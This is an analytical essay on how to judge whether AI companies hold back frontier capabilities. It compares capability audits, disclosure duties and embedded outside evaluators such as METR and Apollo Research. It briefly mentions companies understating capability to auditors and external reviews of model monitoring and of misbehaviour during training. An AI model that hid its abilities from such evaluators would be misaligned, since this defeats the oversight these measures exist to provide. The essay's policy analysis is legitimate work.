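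Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most significant reason for the voter backlash in November's elections. Public attention had put AI on the agenda, but the president could still veto much of the resulting legislation. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all voted for a strong bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thought Congress could still pass narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting.

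### What the public knows

Surveys measure how much people have heard about AI, and how they feel about it, better than they measure what people know. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 48% of US adults said in February that they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and 96% had heard at least a little. But the share who had heard a lot rose only one percentage point from 2025, and Pew had slightly changed the question. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may have heard a lot about AI without knowing that models can find unknown flaws in web browsers.

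Other polls give indirect clues. In a national poll in March by Quinnipiac University (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. If they remembered their expectations correctly, they had underestimated its pace. Stanford HAI (2026) found that experts and ordinary people differ widely in what they expect from AI, including its effects on jobs, the economy and medicine. Ignorance could explain part of the gap, but so could the different interests of people who build AI and people who fear for their jobs.

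By autumn most Americans wanted more caution with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. That poll came a few months after the Hugging Face attack, but without results for the same question from before July, nobody can tell whether the attack raised the 73% figure.

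According to these figures, a majority already wanted caution while knowing few details, which complicates a simple version of Christiano's argument, that people would demand caution if they knew more. They probably lacked the specific knowledge to ask for something in particular, such as a test of one model before its developer uses it for research. A survey could measure that knowledge by listing abilities that AI has and has not reached and asking people which ones it has reached.

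### What else attention brings

*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which the most common preference was to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Politicians can cite either finding. News of a strong American model could strengthen demands for safety rules, while news of a strong Chinese one could be a reason to drop them, much as people at Davos cited DeepSeek-R1 when they called for more American investment.

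Attention also attracts money, even when the news is a warning. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had taken the first formal step towards going public, and that xAI had raised $20 billion, while their leaders were backing slower progress. Investors who hear that a company's models are dangerously capable may value the company more highly. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) quoted the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, who thought people who believed they could control the speed of development were "just deluding themselves", because AI keeps attracting investors and slowing it would probably require rules.

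Badly informed attention can also produce bad rules. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worried that a political backlash would lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building new data centres, a view that has little to do with what any particular model can do. Fist and colleagues were not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they still wanted the government and the public to see more of how companies automate AI research.

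A company can make a release quieter by cutting publicity or by cutting evidence. A developer that skipped the launch event but published its full test results would attract less investment and still inform anyone who read them. Christiano argued for publishing evidence, and most of the harm in this counter-case comes from publicity. Evidence and publicity are hard to separate completely, since journalists turn striking evidence into publicity, as they did with Mythos Preview.

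### Who loses what

| Audience | Loses when a release is quiet | May gain | Other ways to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Early warning of a rival's lead | Less pressure from customers and investors to hurry | Former staff, shared customers, their own tests |
| Governments | Evidence for rules and time to prepare | Less pressure to act in haste | Confidential reports, intelligence agencies |
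| Researchers | Models to study and results to check | Very little | Access by invitation |
| The public | A chance to object before a decision | Less hype | Journalists, whistleblowers, accidents |

Competitors have the best other sources of information, so a company that keeps quiet about its results mostly hides them from everyone else. Researchers have few alternatives to using a model themselves, because reading about it is a poor substitute for testing it. People who defend computer systems can have the same problem. Platformer reported that Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself in July and had to use Chinese ones. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools.

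Companies can inform governments without informing anyone else. In the invented example, a confidential report would raise officials' knowledge of the lead from 20% to 100%, and if nobody leaked it, rivals would speed up by 24 days, the same as with no report. Confidential reporting would satisfy much of Christiano's concern about policy but do far less for Kokotajlo, who feared that a few executives and officials would make the decisions between them. The people he wanted to include, such as independent scientists, members of Congress and employees willing to criticise their own company, would know no more than before.

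## Criteria that do not reward concealment

The company in the invented example loses 75 if it passes the effect-based criterion by hiding three quarters of its four-month lead, and 300 if it passes by giving up three months of that lead. People who want companies to build less need a criterion under which a company loses at least as much by hiding as by holding back. They could change what evaluators measure or what companies have to disclose, but most of these changes create a new way to pass without building less, or depend on information outsiders don't have.

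### A limit on internal capability

Auditors could measure a company's lead directly instead of judging it by rivals' reactions. Suppose they test every model the company has, including those only its staff can use, and fail the company if its best model is more than one month ahead of the best model any rival has released. Publicity doesn't affect the result, so to pass, the company has to give up three months of lead and lose 300. Keeping quiet as well would lose it another 75 without helping it pass.

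The company could still hide part of its lead from the auditors, for example by withholding its best scaffolding. If that made every lead look half its real size, the company could keep two months of lead and lose only 200. This is an improvement, though, because a contract or a law can penalise a company for misleading its auditors but not for an understated press release.

Rivals may be hiding models too. A company that is level with its rivals' internal models but months ahead of their public ones would unfairly fail a test based on public models. Auditors could avoid this with a limit that doesn't depend on rivals, like the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. In that model, the danger lasts as long as a firm's existing capabilities stay above the threshold, even if the firm has stopped developing. A company over the limit would have to wait for safety research to catch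 up. But nobody knows where the threshold is in reality.

The closest to such an audit so far is METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not Anthropic's lead over rivals. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

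Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. An audit limited to public models could have missed much of the change.

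The study also shows how hard it would be to enforce a limit when a company is close to it. Suppose a rule forbade a company from doubling its speed. An estimate of 1.9 would pass, but the interval around it includes many values that would fail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

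METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So two groups with access to the same private report could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. The choice of test also matters. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

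### The reaction that full knowledge would cause

Someone who cares mainly about racing may still want to count rivals' reactions. Evaluators could estimate how much rivals would speed up if they knew the company's true capability, rather than measure how they actually react. For a four-month lead, the estimate is 40 days, however quiet the launch. The company has to cut its lead to one month and lose 300. Evaluators can make the estimate without rivals learning anything, so the evaluation itself speeds nobody up.

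The evaluators would need an audit to find the lead and a forecast to convert it into days of reaction from rivals, as OpenAI's forecasters tried to predict the effects of launching GPT-4. Nobody could check the forecast's accuracy, because rivals would never have the full information. If forecasters think that rivals react by 5 days for each month of lead, the company can keep two months of lead and loses 200. If they think 15 days, it can keep only 20 days of lead and loses about 333. The company would have good reason to argue for the lower number, or to recommend forecasters who already believe it.

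If rivals' reactions depend only on the size of the lead, this criterion is equivalent to the audited limit. It is more informative when novelty, price or ease of use also affect reactions. For example, forecasters might have expected ChatGPT to provoke a stronger reaction than its modest technical lead suggested, which a capability limit would not have captured. Like the plain criterion, however, this criterion would pass almost any launch if rivals were already working at close to full speed.

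### Making silence count against a company

Evaluators could keep the plain effect-based criterion and add a duty to publish. The company would have to release capability evidence for every model, including internal ones, by a fixed deadline or fail automatically. It could no longer pass for 75. Publishing its results would provoke a 40-day reaction, so it would have to give up three months of lead to pass. Evaluators would treat silence as Grossman's apple buyers do, and assume that a silent company's lead is too large.

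The weakness is that a company will publish and fail if it would lose only 150 from a bad verdict but 300 by holding back. Rivals then learn its whole lead and speed up by 40 days, whereas a quiet release would have sped them up by 10 if nothing had leaked. The public learns more, but the acceleration that the criterion was supposed to prevent is worse. The duty restrains the company only if it would lose more than 300 from a bad verdict.

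Evaluators also have to know that a company has something to publish. The California and New York laws do not require companies to tell the public about their internal models. A duty to publish would need to begin when a company starts using a model internally, and someone would need access to the company to check that its list of models was complete. The duty would also need to name the tests, since a company could otherwise comply with a vague statement that its latest model was "strong at coding".

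### Publishing abilities but not methods

Rivals would react less to disclosure if they learned from it that a model was strong but not how to match it. A company could publish its test results, the model's failures and any incidents, and withhold the architecture, training data and methods. Suppose that half of rivals' reaction comes from copying methods. A four-month lead then provokes a reaction of 20 days instead of 40, and the company can pass by giving up two months at a cost of 200. The cost of hiding falls too, since the company could now pass by hiding half of its lead at a cost of 50. Honesty would therefore cost less than before but still more than hiding, so this change has to be combined with a duty to publish.

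It can be hard to decide which facts are about methods. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and risked showing others how to go faster.

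His argument is effect-based, and it may well be right, because a list of the uses of AI that save researchers the most time would help any competitor. It also made concern about racing a reason to withhold evidence of how fast Anthropic was moving, a decision that Anthropic made itself and stood to benefit from commercially.

Evaluators cannot answer some questions about risk from test results alone. To predict whether progress will keep accelerating, they need to know whether shortages of computing power or data, or diminishing returns from better algorithms, will slow it down. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, and Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind it. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what kind of information is missing.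 That makes the redactions easier to judge than silence would be.

### Pooled results

Testers could also publish combined results for several companies' models. In a 2023 online discussion of ARC Evals' report on language model agents, one commenter worried that AI labs might compete for the best score on such tests to prove they had the most capable model, though the commenter wasn't sure this would be bad. The commenter suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all the models, so that the public and governments could see what AI could do without seeing whose model had done it. Someone replied that ARC Evals had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also made it harder to compare models.

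Suppose three companies' models solve 14, 9 and 8 of 20 tasks, and each model solves every task that the weaker ones solve. Testers publish the best score, 14, without naming the company. Officials learn how far AI has advanced, and no company can advertise a victory. The company that solved 9 tasks knows that a competitor is well ahead, but not which one. If only two companies took part, it would know. Publishing how many models solved each task reveals more, because a company can see how many of the tasks it failed were solved by only one other model.

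Pooling does not make the four-month company build less. If the pool includes its models, rivals may still react to the lead, and evaluators cannot attribute the reaction to any one company. The company can also keep its best model out of the pool. In the example, that would lower the published score from 14 to 9, and the public would unknowingly underestimate what AI can do. Pooled results are therefore more useful for informing governments than for judging restraint, and they are useful only if testers can make sure that every company submits its strongest model. METR may be able to try this, since it has already had access to internal models at four companies.

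### Disclosure in confidence

A company can give its results to evaluators or officials and let the public find out later, or only in summary. This alone has little effect on the incentive to hide. The company could report its four-month lead in confidence, launch quietly and still pass the plain effect-based criterion for 75. The incentive changes if the evaluators can publish a verdict, for example that the company's lead is over the limit. The company then has to give up three months of its lead or accept the bad verdict. Rivals would learn something from the verdict, but much less than from the scores.

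A company can reduce the risk that its public reports speed up rivals by delaying them. If rivals would reach the same level without help in four months, a full report published after four months would give them little they could use to speed up. The company could make the delay more trustworthy by publishing a cryptographic hash of its results on the day of the test, as Anthropic did with its descriptions of software flaws, though the hash would not show that it had included every result. Under a joint slowdown, delaying reports to other companies as well as the public would be harmful, because a company could cheat more easily if its competitors noticed late.

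Everything then depends on who the evaluators are, what they can see and what they can publish.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's clause on outside review, which has each company work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

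Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described the accord as a one-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) noted that it created no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it set up no common auditor or single testing method. An auditor's job is to check whether safeguards work, which it could do fully without measuring how far ahead a company is. The clause also does not require anyone to publish the findings.

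Amodei had promised more on 12 September, and Altman had promised to match him with evaluators who had "employee-like access", but the details were harder to agree on. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work, and another would have barred evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

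By mid-November some terms were public.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the internal systems that Anthropic's own risk teams use | No company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
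| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Not settled when announced | Not settled when announced |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not described in detail |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Public findings, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
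| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argued that it could not publish some safety information that would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so it would give evaluators deep access and let them share reasoned conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stay off limits. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared the scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike those banks, however, Anthropic chose its own evaluator.

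METR produced its November report on acceleration under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so the report doesn't show how the embedded team's terms work. Those terms limit redactions to narrow categories set in advance. Outsiders can't tell whether the public will see more until METR publishes an assessment under them.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as the company put it in a quote in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.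 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its own work as essential. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge, partly because none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. So at OpenAI, employee-like access is still only a pledge, and a broader METR assessment of the company's monitoring and a longer Transluce project in early 2027 are only planned. At Anthropic, wider access for SecureBio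 and a role for Hugging Face were still only possibilities in October.

Evaluators are also not fully independent. METR says it takes no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on being invited back. According to The Indian Express, METR and Redwood Research admitted that fear of deterring companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, though they stood by their findings. More than 200 researchers have since signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings and be protected from retaliation.

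### Restraint that others can check

A company that holds back in secret may do some good, but it earns no trust, because outsiders cannot tell it from one that is hiding a powerful model. Anthropic delayed releasing Claude in 2022, but this did not reassure outsiders until the company described it. Rosenstock argued more generally that a company's statement of good intentions cannot work as a signal unless companies that make such statements reliably behave well.

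*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the paper, a commitment is credible when others believe it will be kept. One way to make a commitment credible is to ensure that even an aggressive actor would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise such an actor can pretend to be restrained and wait.

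The invented company shows why this is difficult. If it publicly promises to keep its lead to one month, and keeping the promise costs 300 while breaking it costs 150 in lost goodwill, an observer should expect it to break the promise. If its lead would otherwise grow to eight months, keeping the promise costs 700. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to someone who has become much more powerful. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge or their aims change after a promise is made. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years before the company rewrote it.

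Actions that make a promise difficult or impossible to break may be more convincing than penalties. A company might give an outside body the power to stop a training run, or agree to a limit on its chips that others can verify. No leading company is known to have done either. Without such commitments, outsiders could still check a company's restraint if evaluators could test all of its models on a regular schedule, including between launches, and publish their verdict and the gaps in their evidence without the company's permission. METR's terms at Anthropic come close to this, but METR has no agreed limit to measure the company against.

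### The case for the plain criterion

Supporters of the plain effect-based criterion have good answers to these objections. If the concern is racing, competitors' behaviour is what matters. A limit on internal capability would penalise a company for a strong model that it had never released and that had not made any competitor speed up. It would also stop Anthropic from doing the research on frontier models that it was founded to do, yet it would allow a launch like ChatGPT's.

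Companies can also game capability scores. A company that wants customers will train its model to do well on tests, and one that wants to stay below a limit can give auditors a weaker setup. Judging a company by its competitors' reactions doesn't require the company's cooperation, so evaluators don't have to soften their verdict to keep access.

These arguments are strongest for loud launches, where outsiders can see much of the reaction, and weak for quiet ones, where rivals may respond out of sight. Using both criteria would catch the company with a hidden four-month lead, which would fail the audit, and a company that caused a rush with a small lead, which would fail the effect test. But someone would have to pay for the audit, and a company could fail because its rivals overreacted.

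The table uses the invented company with a four-month lead and assumes that a bad verdict costs it more than 350.

| Criterion or disclosure rule | Who measures what | Cheapest way to pass | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain effect-based criterion | Anyone, from rivals' visible reactions | Hide three quarters of the lead (75) | Rewards hiding |
| Audited limit on internal capability | Auditors, from tests of every model | Give up three months (300) | Auditors may miss abilities, and nobody has agreed the limit |
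| Reaction expected under full knowledge | Auditors and forecasters, from the true lead | Give up three months (300) | Nobody can check the forecast |
| Effect-based criterion with a duty to publish | Anyone judges reactions; a body with access checks disclosure | Give up three months (300) | Publishing may speed rivals up |
| Duty to publish abilities but not methods | The same, from results alone | Give up two months (200) if half the reaction comes from methods | The company decides what counts as a method |
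| Pooled results | Testers, from several companies' models | No company gets a verdict, so it keeps its lead | The best model may be missing from the pool |
| Disclosure in confidence | Evaluators or officials, from private evidence | Stay quiet (75), or give up three months (300) if evaluators publish a verdict on the lead | The public has to trust the evaluators |
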